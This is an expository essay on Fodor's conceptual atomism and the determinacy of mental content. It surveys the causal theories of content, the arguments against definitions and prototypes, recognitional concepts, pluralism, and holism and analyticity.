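# Conceptual atomism and the determinacy of mental content

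## Mental content and what it takes to make it determinate

Concepts are the mental items that make up thoughts. Conceptual atomism is the view in the philosophy of mind that most concepts people express with single words, such as DOG, WATER and DOORKNOB, have no parts, and that each means what it does whatever other concepts a person has. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) gave the view its best-known form. He combined it with an account of meaning on which an inner symbol means *dog* because a law, or something close to one, connects the property of being a dog with occurrences of the symbol. In *Concepts*, Fodor (1998) called the combination informational atomism and said that, as far as he could tell, nobody else thought it had any chance of being true.

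Much depends on whether a causal law can give a symbol a single definite content, so that it means *dog* and not something else that is present whenever dogs are. It also matters whether people with different beliefs share that content, and whether it stays the same from one use to the next.

### One thinker's symbol for dogs

Suppose that Maya sees a terrier and thinks that a dog is loose. The next morning she hears barking and wonders whether dogs dream. According to the representational theory of mind, each episode involves an inner symbol, and the two symbols share a part. Philosophers write the name of that part in capitals, as DOG. It is a mental representation, an inner state that stands for something, and it is a concept because it recurs as a constituent of whole thoughts. A thought is a belief rather than a hope because of the role it plays in her mental life. In a picture Fodor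 borrows from Stephen Schiffer, to believe something is to have a symbol with that meaning in one's "belief box".

Some philosophers deny that concepts are mental representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes two alternative views, that concepts are abilities (such as telling cats from non-cats) and that they are abstract objects. Christopher Peacocke, who holds the second view, objects that there may be concepts no human being will ever acquire, and these can hardly be representations in anybody's mind. The usual reply distinguishes types from tokens. Each occurrence of DOG in Maya's thinking is a token, a particular event with a date, and the type is the kind to which those tokens belong. A concept that nobody has acquired is a type without tokens. Two people share a concept when their tokens belong to the same type, though much of the disagreement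 among philosophers is about what puts two tokens in the same type.

A token also has a physical form, its vehicle, which in Maya's case is presumably some pattern of activity in her brain. Its content is what it stands for. Inspecting the vehicle will not reveal the content. Fodor gives the example of a drawing of a triangle. A person can use the same drawing to think about triangles, equilateral triangles, three-sided figures or closed figures in general. Yet tokens have their effects in thinking through their vehicles. Alan Turing showed how a machine sensitive only to the form of its symbols could still get from true premises to true conclusions, and the representational theory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* explains it, treats the mind as a machine of that sort.

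For this to work, the symbols need something like grammar. According to Fodor's "language of thought" hypothesis, inner symbols combine as words do, and the content of a complex symbol depends only on the contents of its parts and their arrangement. A finite stock of simple symbols then yields an unlimited number of thoughts, and anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Given this hypothesis, a theory of content need only explain how the simple symbols get their content. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Review of Jerry A. Fodor’s Concepts Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong*, point out that Fodor needs a law connecting dogs with DOG but no separate law connecting dog owners with DOG OWNER, because the complex concept gets its content from DOG and OWNER.

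"Content" can mean either of two things that the logician Gottlob Frege distinguished. The reference of a symbol is the object or property it picks out, and its sense is the way it presents that object or property. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" refer to the same man, but it can be news to someone that Orwell was Blair. Frege's explanation is that the names differ in sense. In 1998, Fodor held that the content of a simple concept is only its reference. He accepted the consequence that WATER and H2O have the same content, though this sounds wrong. He agreed that they are different concepts, but he located the difference in the mental symbols that carry the content, which take the place of Frege's modes of presentation. The symbol H2O, unlike WATER, has a symbol for hydrogen among its parts.

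If reference is the only content a symbol has, a symbol whose reference is indeterminate has no definite content. By contrast, a Fregean who could not say exactly what DOG refers to might still say that it has a definite sense.

### Getting content out of causes

Fodor wanted to explain content without using terms that already involve it, such as "means", "refers" or "is about". Philosophers call this naturalism about content. The sign "%" means *percent* because people have agreed to use it that way, but Maya's DOG cannot have got its meaning from an agreement, since people need thoughts before they can agree on anything. Paul Grice analysed what a speaker means by an utterance in terms of the effect the speaker intends to have on an audience. That may well be right about utterances, but an intention itself has content, so the analysis leaves the content of mental states unexplained.

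Causation is an obvious candidate for what makes mental content determinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces current interest in it to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe, who asked what makes a photograph a photograph of Judy and not of her identical twin Trudy. Resemblance cannot be the answer, because the photograph resembles both twins. It is a photograph of Judy because she stood in front of the camera.

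One ordinary sense of "means" involves only causal connections. Smoke means fire, and the rings in a tree stump mean the age of the tree. Grice called this natural meaning. It cannot be false, because if there was no fire, then the smoke did not mean fire. This is a problem for the naturalist, since thoughts are often false. A causal theorist therefore has to start with connections that leave no room for error and explain how symbols can misrepresent.

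A causal theory must also yield determinate content. A symbol's content is determinate if some fact makes it one thing rather than any rival candidate. A symbol can have determinate content without being precise. DOG may have borderline cases, such as the offspring of a dog and a wolf, and still definitely mean *dog* and not *dog or fox*. Nor does determinacy depend on whether anyone can find out what the symbol means. Fodor insists that what meaning is and how we know about it are separate questions, and that the former comes first.

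On the crudest causal theory, DOG means whatever causes it. This theory fails to make content determinate in three ways, and a remedy for one need not help with the others.

Suppose Maya sees a fox at dusk and it triggers her mental symbol DOG. Intuitively, she has made a mistake. But if DOG means whatever causes it, and both dogs and foxes cause it, then it seems to mean *dog or fox*, and she has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

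A symbol could also mean any of several links in the causal chain that produces it. When Maya looks at a real dog in good light, the dog causes a pattern of light on her retina, the pattern causes activity further in, and that activity causes DOG. The distality problem is to explain why DOG means *dog* and not *retinal projection of a dog*, when both cause the symbol. Counting only what causes DOG under normal conditions (close up, in daylight, with nothing in the way) doesn't solve this problem, even if it excludes foxes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories explains, the retinal projection is there even in perfect viewing conditions, and it causes the symbol every time the dog does.

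Finally, some things are always present together. Wherever there is a dog, there is also a connected set of dog parts, in the same place and for the same length of time. Seeing the dog in better light does not separate the two, and neither does moving along the causal chain, since both are at the same point on it. If DOG means dog and not connected set of dog parts, causal correlation alone does not seem to explain why.

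Fodor's own proposal, asymmetric dependence, primarily addresses the fox case. It holds that foxes cause DOG only because dogs do, and not the other way round. Other theorists appeal to evolved functions or to the circumstances in which a creature learned the symbol. According to the same encyclopedia entry, no proposal has yet won general agreement.

### Three theses that often travel together

"Atomism" refers to more than one claim. Structural atomism is the thesis that most concepts expressed by single words have no other concepts as parts. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, call concepts without structure primitive or atomic, and add that what it means for a concept to have structure is a separate question.

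Semantic atomism is the view that the content of a simple concept does not depend on its relations to other concepts. *Atomism, Concepts, and Polysemy* (Lemanek, 2021) distinguishes it from its rivals by how each responds to an argument taken from the philosopher Michael Devitt. The argument has two premises: some of the inferences a symbol takes part in constitute its meaning, and if some of them do, they all do. It concludes that they all do. Holists accept the argument. Molecularists agree that some inferences constitute meaning but deny that all of them must. Semantic atomists deny that any do. Fodor's example is the concept BACHELOR. Being a bachelor necessarily involves being unmarried, but he attributes this necessity to the property and not to anything in the thinker's head, so a person could have BACHELOR without having UNMARRIED.

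Informational semantics holds that a lawlike causal relation between a property and a symbol constitutes the symbol's content. Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, gives the strict version, on which such relations alone constitute content.

Fodor held all three views, but they are separable. This is easiest to see from positions that accept only one of them.

The concept RED seems to imply COLOUR. If COLOUR were a part of RED, removing it should leave some other meaning behind, as removing *unmarried* from *bachelor* leaves *male*. But nothing is just like red except for not being a colour. One response is that RED has no parts, and the mind contains a separate rule, a "meaning postulate", which licenses the inference from RED to COLOUR and which anyone who has RED must accept. RED is then structurally atomic, but its content depends on its inferential link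 to another concept, whereas Fodor holds that causal laws determine content. Fodor rejects the proposal because he sees no principled way to decide which inferences should count as meaning postulates, though he does not claim that it is incoherent.

Semantic atomism can also stand alone. Prototypes, or summaries of what typical members of a category are like, strongly affect how people categorise, learn and remember. In their review of Fodor, Laurence and Margolis suggest treating a prototype as one component of a concept and an atomic core as another, with only the core settling reference. On this view DOG has parts, but its prototype (perhaps including something about barking and tails) has no bearing on what it means. The theory of the core could be Fodor's or another atomistic theory, such as one based on biological function.

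Informational semantics can be held without conceptual atomism. *Prinz's Naturalistic Theory of Intentional Content* (Artiga, 2014) describes how Jesse Prinz builds concepts out of representations derived from perception and still gives an informational theory of their content. Fodor notes that informational semantics alone requires laws only about the properties that primitive concepts express. If DOORKNOB had a definition in terms of A, B and C, laws about A, B and C would be enough, and the content of DOORKNOB would depend on the contents of the concepts for A, B and C. A law about doorknobs is required only if DOORKNOB has no parts.

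This independence has a limit. Once an analysis reaches symbols that have no parts, the strict form of informational semantics implies semantic atomism about them, because it leaves nothing for inferences to contribute. The converse does not hold, and evidence about structure does not by itself establish anything about content. *Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content* (2020) makes the related argument that the evidence usually offered for atomism fits equally well with structured concepts that have complex contents.

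### Neutral content

If all three theses are true, content should be very stable. In Lemanek's example, Homer knew nothing about hydrogen but could still have had the same concept WATER as we do, because his beliefs about water played no part in making it a concept of water. Content of this sort is neutral. It is belief-neutral if it is the same whatever else the thinker believes, and context-neutral if it is the same on every occasion of use.

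An atomist can accept that beliefs help connect a concept to the things it represents. Maya's DOG responds to dogs partly because she knows what they look like and that they bark, and without some such knowledge there might be no reliable connection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor holds that this knowledge sustains the connection without being part of the content. Someone else's DOG could be connected to dogs by smell, or by asking a vet, and would still have the same content.

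The central objection is that atomic contents look neutral only because the atomist has left out something that helps determine them. Holists say this is the thinker's other beliefs. Contextualists say it is the occasion of use, without which the symbol has no definite content to keep constant.

Mental content can be neutral without being determinate, or the reverse. Everyone's DOG might be indeterminate between dogs and retinal projections in the same way, which would make its content neutral but indeterminate. Or each person's DOG might have a definite content that nobody else shares, so that its content is determinate but not neutral. An argument that defends one property may therefore not support the other.

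### What a theory has to deliver

A theory of content in Fodor's style has to assign each simple symbol one content, which means excluding the foxes, the retinal projections and the connected dog parts. It also has to allow for error, so that Maya's thought about the fox comes out false. These two demands are hard to meet without appealing to meaning, which the theory must also avoid. It can't exclude foxes by counting only those causes of DOG that DOG is about, because aboutness is what it has to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories identifies this as the recurring problem with attempts to separate the right causes from the wrong ones, since they risk reintroducing semantic notions.

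Different people must also be able to share the same contents. Fodor treats this as non-negotiable because psychological generalisations depend on it. "Thirsty people seek water", for example, is supposed to be true of people in general. He argues that if everybody else's concept WATER differs in content from his, then he is the only person who has ever wanted a drink of water, and the generalisation applies to him alone.

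## The case for concepts without parts

Fodor's atomism, in the formulation that Stainton and Viger (2000) quote in a review of his 1998 book, is the claim that meeting the conditions for having one concept never requires meeting the conditions for having another. This rules out parts, because if DOG had ANIMAL as a part, nobody could have DOG without having ANIMAL. The claim covers only concepts expressed by simple words. "Mailman" is a compound, so an atomist can agree that its concept contains MAN.

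The case for atomism is mostly negative. Fodor considers three things a structured concept might be: a definition, a prototype, or an abstraction from the thinker's beliefs. He argues that each proposal fails and concludes that concepts have no structure. Daniel Weiskopf, in *Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content*, calls atomism a defensive position for this reason. An argument by elimination fails if it omits a viable alternative, and Weiskopf thinks Fodor's list is too short. The proposal about beliefs leads to holism and to the problem of how people can share concepts, so the arguments below concern definitions and prototypes.

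### The search for definitions

On the classical theory, BACHELOR has UNMARRIED and MAN as parts and applies to whatever satisfies both. Definitions would thus explain what concepts refer to. They would also explain how a child learns BACHELOR, by putting its parts together, and why the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" is safe, since the premise already contains the conclusion.

The argument against the theory is short:

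1. If the concept a word expresses has parts, those parts form a definition: conditions that everything the word applies to meets and that nothing else meets.
2. Most words have no definition.
3. So most of the concepts that words express have no parts.

Defenders of the second premise usually point out that people have looked for definitions and found very few. A psychology textbook from Lumen Learning describes a dog that lost her bark with age, though nobody doubted that she was still a dog. Having blood and breathing are safer conditions, but people meet them too. Scientific terms are not much easier to define. When an astronomical organisation tried to define "planet", some astronomers complained that the definition might exclude Neptune.

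Failure to find definitions does not prove that there are none, though. People follow rules of grammar that they cannot state, and they may use definitions that they cannot state either. If so, those definitions should affect how people understand sentences.

In *Against definitions*, Fodor, Garrett and colleagues (1980) looked for such effects. They also reviewed the role of definitions in accounts of reference, inference, comprehension and concept learning, and argued that accounts without definitions do better in all four areas. Their best-known evidence concerns causative verbs such as "kill", which many linguists analyse as "cause to die". If a hearer unpacks "kill" this way, "Jones killed Smith" has a hidden structure in which Smith is the subject of DIE inside a larger clause about causing. They used people's judgements of how closely related the words in a sentence seem, assuming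 that these reflect how far apart the words are in the underlying structure. They concluded that sentences like "Jones killed Smith" do not have this hidden structure.

The weak point is the assumption that perceived relatedness depends on structural distance. *Related intuitions and the mental representation of causative verbs in adults* reports tests with three different techniques, none of which showed this dependence. If that is right, the original experiments could not have detected a definition even if every hearer was using one. This removes a piece of evidence that "kill" has no parts, without showing that it has any.

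Stringer (2012) offers some evidence against atomism. He varied components of word meaning and tested whether the syntax of children as young as two years and ten months varied with them. It did, and he concludes that children acquire lexical concepts piecemeal, so the concepts must be made of pieces. An atomist will accept the data but dispute the inference from piecemeal acquisition to parts. A child can learn about an action bit by bit, as she learns about dogs, without each discovery becoming part of the concept.

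Pitt (1999) thinks definitions are plainly useful in theories of language, but says that most philosophers, logicians and linguists have given them up, and that cognitive scientists came to regard the 1980 arguments as definitive. The experiments alone don't justify that much confidence. The better reason to doubt definitions is still that almost nobody can produce one for an ordinary word.

Even if the second premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow unless the first is true as well. The first premise could be false, because a concept could have parts that don't form a definition.

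### Typical fruit and typical odd numbers

Prototype theory takes this option. If DOG contains BARKS, HAS FOUR LEGS and HAS A TAIL as features of the typical dog, then a dog that can no longer bark is just a less typical dog. The theory predicts that attempts to find definitions will fail, and it also has experimental support. In studies by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, people rated some members of a category as better examples than others, such as robins over penguins as examples of birds, and they were quicker to confirm that the better examples belonged to the category. These results naturally suggested that a concept consists of typical features, and that a thing belongs to the category if it has enough of them.

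Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested that inference by running the same kinds of experiment on concepts that do have definitions. They used four categories that other psychologists had studied (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and four that seem well defined (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure). In the first experiment, people rated how good an example each item was. In the second, the experimenters timed people as they confirmed that items belonged to a category. The results for the well-defined categories were similar to those for the others, with graded ratings and faster responses to better examples. People will say, for instance, that 400 is a better even number than 798.

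The third experiment tested whether participants gave graded ratings only because they had failed to see that evenness does not come in degrees. Armstrong and her colleagues asked new participants directly whether membership in each category was a matter of degree, and then had them do the rating task. The participants judged that being an odd number is not a matter of degree, but still gave odd numbers graded ratings.

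Graded ratings cannot show that a concept consists of typical features, because people also give them for ODD NUMBER, and nobody thinks that resembling 3 makes a number odd. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that people may have both a concept and a separate procedure for quickly identifying the things that fall under it, and that ratings and response times reflect the procedure.

This gives the atomist only limited support. If ODD NUMBER has a core that is distinct from the identification procedure, the most plausible core is a definition, something like *whole number that two does not divide evenly*, which is a structured concept. The experiments remove a popular reason for thinking that FRUIT is a prototype, but they leave open whether the core of FRUIT has parts. Armstrong and her colleagues also doubt that lists of features can describe mental categories in general, but they give a separate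 argument for this, since the ratings alone would not support it.

### Pet fish

The atomist's main argument against prototypes is about combination. People constantly understand sentences that they have never met before. *Concepts and Categorization* gives the example TROUT FLASHLIGHT, which a person can put together on the spot from TROUT and FLASHLIGHT. (In a conversation about fishing it would presumably be a flashlight for catching trout and not one with a trout painted on it.) Fodor explains this ability, productivity, by the compositionality of the language of thought, and he and Ernest Lepore turn the explanation against prototypes:

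1. Concepts combine compositionally. Anyone who has the simple concepts and the rules can form the complex concept, and the complex concept has no constituents that the simple ones did not supply.
2. Prototypes do not combine compositionally.
3. So concepts are not prototypes.

The standard example supporting the second premise is the concept PET FISH. The typical pet is perhaps a dog or a cat, and the typical fish might be a cod. But the typical pet fish lives in a bowl and eats fish flakes, and neither feature is part of the prototype of PET or FISH. People know about the bowl because they have seen goldfish. If PET FISH were its prototype, someone who had PET and FISH and knew how to combine them could still be unable to think about pet fish, which seems wrong.

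Weiskopf accepts the facts about pet fish but not what Fodor and Lepore conclude from them. Following Jesse Prinz and Philip Robbins, he says compositionality depends on what concepts *can* do. Productivity requires that people be able to build PET FISH from PET and FISH alone when they have no other relevant information, but it allows them to add what they know about goldfish. Even if every complex concept people actually used had extra features, they might still have been able to form those concepts without the extra features.

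This seems right about productivity, and it does weaken the first premise, but the atomist has another argument. Suppose that Maya first builds PET FISH mechanically and later, after a visit to a pet shop, adds the bowl. Her concept seems to have meant *pet fish* both before and after the visit. If so, it kept its meaning while her prototype changed. Weiskopf can reply that only the reference stayed constant and that Maya now has a second concept with that reference. This reply depends on the main claim of his pluralism, that one person can have many concepts of the same thing.

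### Do people assume that penguins stay typical?

A prototype theorist might try to save composition with a default rule that we assume a more specific kind of thing has the typical features of the general kind unless we have reason to think otherwise. We would then assume that an uncomfortable sofa has a backrest, because sofas typically do and being uncomfortable is no reason to doubt it.

Connolly, Fodor and colleagues (2007), in *Why stereotypes don't even make good defaults*, tested whether people follow this rule. They asked participants how likely sentences such as "Penguins live in cold climates" were to be true. Other participants rated the same sentences with a modifier typical of the category ("flightless penguins"), an atypical one ("solitary penguins") or two atypical ones ("solitary migrant penguins"). All three kinds of modification lowered the ratings. Being solitary has no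 obvious bearing on climate, so participants who followed the rule should have rated "Solitary penguins live in cold climates" as likely to be true as the unmodified sentence.

Connolly and colleagues add that following the rule would be a mistake, since it would lead people to make an indefinite number of bad bets about special cases. On their account, a person who reads or hears the phrase "Lithuanian hair" just combines the concepts LITHUANIAN and HAIR. She then draws any conclusions about what such hair is like from her general knowledge.

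Jönsson and Hampton (2007), in *On prototypes as defaults*, object that the experiment exaggerates the effect, because no participant saw both versions of a sentence. They used the same materials but showed participants the two versions together and asked which was more likely to be true, or whether they were equally likely. Participants chose "equally likely" in 69% of comparisons with a typical modifier, 61% with an atypical one and 60% with two atypical ones. When participants preferred the plain sentence, they were asked to explain why. In the atypical cases, 77% of the meaningful explanations were either that the plain sentence was a more sensible thing to say or that background knowledge made the modified one less likely to be true, for example that unripe peaches are less likely to be juicy. That leaves fewer than one comparison in ten in which a modifier lowered people's confidence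 for neither reason.

The two methods may measure slightly different things, because people who see both sentences side by side have an incentive to be consistent that people who see only one lack. Still, the second experiment makes it hard to accept that people generally refuse to carry typical features over.

It is also doubtful that prototype theories need the rule. Jönsson and Hampton find that none of several published models requires it. In one, thinking of a *brown* apple gives extra weight to colour, and since the weights are relative, roundness counts for less. In another, a feature found in only one of the two prototypes normally passes into the combination at half its weight. If ratings of likelihood reflect the weights at all, both models predict some loss of confidence. In a replication of the original study, features that were stronger for the plain noun also tended to be stronger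 for the modified one, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.45. This fits the view that people build the complex prototype partly from the simple one, though correlations of that size leave most of the variation unexplained.

Jönsson and Hampton also found that people, when they had a preference, thought it more likely that all strawberries have seeds than that all Lithuanian strawberries do. This is a logical mistake, because if all strawberries have seeds then the Lithuanian ones do too. Jönsson and Hampton explain it by saying that people judge by resemblance to a typical strawberry, and a Lithuanian strawberry resembles it less.

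That explanation may well be right, but it concerns how people make judgements. Armstrong and her colleagues had already shown that people use typicality in judgements about odd numbers, even though typicality cannot be what makes a number odd. The same might be true of the strawberries. Neither set of results settles whether STRAWBERRY *is* a prototype or only has one attached, so the argument against prototypes still depends mostly on PET FISH.

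### Recognising what a concept applies to

Fodor also used compositionality against a different kind of view, on which having a concept requires being able to do something. A recognitional concept, as he defines it, is one that a person has only if she can recognise instances of it. RED is the usual example. It is tempting to say that somebody who cannot tell red things by looking does not really have the concept. Fodor argues that there are no recognitional concepts at all:

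1. Concepts are compositional: a complex concept derives its content from the contents of its constituents.
2. Abilities to recognise things are not compositional.
3. So no concept has an ability to recognise things among the conditions for having it.

The second premise is very plausible. A person might be excellent at recognising pets and at recognising fish but hopeless at recognising pet fish. Fodor also imagines the Night-Flying Bluebird, a blue bird that sings after dark. Nobody can see that it is blue in the conditions in which they can hear it sing at night. He intends the argument to cover every ability to find out about a concept's instances, so if it works, being able to tell dogs from foxes is not part of having the concept DOG.

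Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, grants the second premise but denies that the conclusion follows. Suppose that having BLUE requires being able to recognise blue things. Then having BLUE DOG requires this ability too, because nobody can have BLUE DOG without having BLUE. Ordinary compositionality requires only that the content of BLUE DOG depend on the contents of BLUE and DOG. BLUE supplies the property of being blue, and it does not also have to supply an ability that combines with another ability to produce skill at spotting blue dogs.

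Fodor's conclusion requires a stronger principle, on which complex concepts must get their semantic properties from their constituents and constituents must pass on *all* of theirs. He motivates it by pointing out that anyone who has BLUE DOG must thereby have BLUE. He reasons that if the conditions for having BLUE did not carry over to BLUE DOG, a person might satisfy the conditions for BLUE DOG without satisfying those for BLUE. Jacob answers that the ordinary principle already prevents this, because BLUE is a constituent of BLUE DOG and a person who lacks BLUE cannot build the complex concept.

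Jacob then uses the stronger, two-way principle against Fodor, in an argument he takes from Paul Horwich. According to Fodor, having DOG consists in a lawlike connection, which he calls locking, between a mind and the property of being a dog. By the two-way principle, the conditions for having DOG must carry over to BLUE DOG, as Fodor demanded of recognition. But no creature's brain has ever locked onto blue dogs, since there aren't any (dyed ones aside). So locking does not carry over either, and Fodor's argument would show that having DOG does not consist in locking.

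Fodor could reply that a law can hold without instances, so perhaps a blue dog *would* cause BLUE DOG if there were one. Or he could say that only simple concepts require locking and that complex ones take their content from their parts. The second reply is more natural, since he needs no separate law for DOG OWNER. But a defender of recognitional concepts seems able to say the same thing, that recognition is a condition for having RED and that complex concepts inherit their content from concepts like RED. The argument therefore gives Fodor no advantage over that defender. It still supports a weaker conclusion about content, that if recognitional abilities do not combine, the content BLUE contributes to BLUE DOG cannot be such an ability.

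### Parts without definitions

In Weiskopf's view, the arguments for atomism overlook concepts that have limited structure. Psychologists explain how people categorise and reason by attributing complex representations to them, including prototypes and causal models. A causal model records how a category's features depend on one another, as when a person thinks that happiness makes cats purr. WHEEL might contain ROUND, CAN ROLL and a link by which the first explains the second. Weiskopf argues that when such explanations succeed, they give provisional reason to think that concepts really have these parts, and a few features are far less than everything a person believes about wheels.

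The atomist can argue against any particular bundle. Suppose that CANCER is a causal model of the disease. Ada has no such model and knows only that cancer is the disease her uncle had. Yet she can wonder whether cancer is curable, so she seems to have the concept. Beth doesn't know about Ada's uncle but knows that smokers often get cancer, and she has the concept too. Whatever piece of information one proposes as a part of CANCER, somebody could lack it and still have the concept. The atomist concludes that the concept is a bare symbol to which people attach different information.

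Weiskopf replies that this shows at most that no *particular* other concept is necessary for having CANCER. The atomist needs the stronger claim that a person could have CANCER without any other concepts. That doesn't follow, and Ada and Beth each have some. Similarly, a club that can survive the loss of any one member might not survive the loss of them all. Weiskopf suggests that Ada and Beth have different concepts of cancer. Both concepts refer to cancer, so they have the same referential content, but they differ in what he calls cognitive content, the properties under which each woman represents cancer.

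If a concept has both a reference and a cognitive content, a thinker can make two kinds of error. Someone who mistakes a ferret for a cat applies CAT to something outside its reference. If the person's concept of a cat includes HAS A TAIL, they can also correctly classify a tailless Manx as a cat while misrepresenting it as having a tail. Since a concept can include features that its referents lack, cognitive content does not determine reference.

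Weiskopf thinks that one person can also have several concepts of the same thing. Nobody has found a single model that accounts for everything people do with a category. People may rely on a prototype when they sort ordinary birds, and on beliefs about parentage when they consider whether a bird could look and eat like an insect. He therefore holds that there is no such thing as *the* concept of a bird, a position he calls pluralism.

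The atomist can describe the same facts differently. Laurence and Margolis set out two options for a theory of concepts, one in which concepts have several types of structure and one in which they are atomic but linked to several types of structure. On the second option, Ada and Beth share an atomic concept but link different things to it. It isn't obvious what experiment could decide whether to call the bird prototype part of a concept or something linked to it.

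Pluralism also ends up with something that resembles an atom. Fodor imagines someone who learns that Jackson was a painter and that Pollock was a painter, and nothing else about either. She can still wonder whether they were the same man, so she has two concepts containing the same information. Weiskopf agrees that two concepts can have the same content. He proposes that she has opened two mental files with the same contents but different addresses in memory. An address has no informative parts and stays the same when the file's contents change, which is much what Fodor wanted from an unstructured symbol.

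The two sides are closer still on reference. Weiskopf accepts that not all concepts can be complex, so some primitives must get their content without having parts. He also accepts that even a structured concept usually refers independently of its features, and he regards a causal relation to the referent as the natural explanation. Someone who rejects structural atomism can therefore still need the kind of theory of reference that Fodor was trying to give.

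Atomists need an explanation of reference more urgently than other theorists do. If DOG were a definition, it would refer to whatever satisfied its parts, and if it were a prototype, it might refer to whatever was similar enough to it. If DOG has no parts, neither explanation is available, and the arguments from definitions and from PET FISH don't supply another. Those arguments are compatible with DOG being an unstructured symbol that refers to dogs, to dogs or foxes, or to nothing.

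## Holism and the requirement that concepts be shared

A symbol without parts could still get its meaning from other symbols. A rook in chess has no parts that matter to the game, but it is a rook because of how it moves and what it can do to the other pieces. Many philosophers and psychologists have likewise thought that the concept DOG means what it does at least partly because of its inferential role, the pattern of inferences it takes part in, such as the inference from "Rex is a dog" to "Rex is an animal". If they are right, semantic atomism is false whether or not DOG has parts.

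Once some inferences matter to meaning, it is hard to say why the rest don't. Devitt (1995), in *A Critique of the Case for Semantic Holism*, says that every case for holism can be reduced to three steps:

1. A symbol's meaning consists at least partly of inferences in which it takes part.
2. If any of those inferences belong to its meaning, they all do.
3. So its meaning includes every one of them.

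The first premise is most tempting for logical words. Someone who hears that it is cold and wet, and sees no reason to conclude that it is cold, doesn't seem to have the concept AND. After accepting this, it is easy to say something similar about DOG and ANIMAL.

Atomists reject that step. Maya may be disposed to infer that a watch has a battery, but according to *Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content*, atomists think this has no effect on which concept her WATCH is. On their view, WATCH could play almost any role in her reasoning, however strange, and still be WATCH. Molecularists, who reject the second premise instead, might say that the meaning of "kill" depends on its links to "cause" and "die" but not on what anyone believes about murder rates.

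According to Devitt, Fodor rejects the first premise mainly because he accepts the second and thinks holism is crazy. Fodor reasons that if some inferences constitute meaning, then all do, and since not all do, none do. He therefore needs the second premise as much as any holist does. If it is false, both the argument for holism and this argument for atomism fail. Devitt agrees that holism is crazy but thinks Fodor is quite wrong about the second premise.

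### Which inferences could count?

The traditional view is that the inferences that matter are the analytic ones. A sentence is analytic if its meaning alone makes it true, as "bachelors are unmarried" seems to be. It is synthetic if its truth also depends on what the world is like, as with "bachelors live alone".

In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), the American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that nobody had managed to explain the distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences. One definition counts a sentence as analytic if swapping synonyms turns it into a truth of logic, as replacing "bachelors" with "unmarried men" turns "bachelors are unmarried" into "unmarried men are unmarried". This definition depends on an account of what makes two words synonyms. A dictionary only records that people already use them that way. Defining synonyms as words that can replace each other without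 affecting what is necessarily true relies on a kind of necessity that needs explaining as much as analyticity does.

Quine also argued that experience bears on beliefs jointly, not one at a time. When a prediction fails, people can give up any of the beliefs that led to it, so no belief is safe from revision just because of what it means. If cats turned out to be robots controlled from Mars, to use Hilary Putnam's example, people might well give up the belief that cats are animals and go on talking about cats.

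In their 1992 book *Holism*, Fodor and Lepore use "anatomism" for any view on which an expression's meaning depends at least partly on its relations to other expressions. As Yen explains in *Non-holistic Meaning Anatomism and the No-Principled-Basis Consideration*, they think that anatomism, including molecularism, inevitably collapses into holism. Without analyticity, they see no principled basis for saying that the inference from "dog" to "animal" helps determine what "dog" means and the inference from "dog" to "good pet" doesn't. Their conclusion is conditional, though. Boghossian, in *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, quotes them as saying that theories based on conceptual role are false if Quine is right about the analytic/synthetic distinction, which they suspect he is.

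Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, also use compositionality to argue that a theory that bases meaning on inference needs analyticity. Suppose a farmer thinks that brown cows are dangerous, but not cows or brown things in general. The inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" is part of the role that "brown cow" plays for him, but it doesn't come from the role of "brown" or the role of "cow". Since the meaning of "brown cow" does come from the meanings of the two words, it can't be the phrase's whole inferential role. It could at most be the part that the words themselves supply, such as the inference to "animal", and an inference that holds because of what the words mean is analytic.

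Holists usually cite Quine in their support, but Fodor and Lepore conclude that Devitt's argument for holism is unsound whether or not any inferences are analytic. If some are, there is a principled difference between inferences, and the argument's second premise loses its support. If none are, no inferences can constitute meaning, and the first premise is false.

In *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality* (1993), Ned Block replied that a holist can include the inference from "cow" to "dangerous if brown" in the role of the farmer's word "cow". The role of "brown cow" then does come from the roles of its parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), Block thinks the objection then loses its force because anyone who excludes this inference from the role of "cow" has already assumed that holism is false. This seems right as a defence of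 holism, but it doesn't help molecularists, who want to exclude the farmer's beliefs about brown cows from the role of "cow".

Molecularists can reply better by questioning how much Quine showed. Fodor and Lepore themselves call the step from "no principled difference" to "all or none" a slippery slope argument, and say such arguments are notorious for leading from true premises to false conclusions. And the point about revision concerns how people respond to evidence. Fodor separates what a concept applies to from how people find out, and he accepts that almost anything could be evidence that a cat is nearby, given the right background beliefs. A molecularist can make the same separation. There might be a fact about which inferences constitute the meaning of "cat", even if nobody could discover it by reflection and people would abandon some of those inferences given strange enough evidence.

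She still has to say what that fact consists in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have become more optimistic about finding a workable version of the analytic/synthetic distinction, but the proposals remain controversial. For now, "if some, then all" is better described as a challenge to molecularists than as something Fodor or the holists have established.

### Why "bachelors are unmarried" seems true by definition

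If there are no analytic truths about simple concepts, atomists have to explain why there seem to be some. Nearly everyone feels that BACHELOR is connected to UNMARRIED in a way that it is not connected to LIVES ALONE.

Fodor's explanation, which adapts an idea of Putnam's, is based on how people identify things. Maya has many ways of telling whether something is a dog. She can look at it, listen to it or ask a vet, and if one method proved unreliable she could use the others. She has only one way of telling whether someone is a bachelor, which is to find out whether he is an unmarried man. She might ask his sister or check a register of marriages, but these help only because they are ways of finding out whether he is married. So she can't imagine discovering that bachelors are married after all, because she would have no way left to tell that the people in question were bachelors. According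 to Fodor, she mistakes this fact about how she identifies bachelors for a fact about what BACHELOR means.

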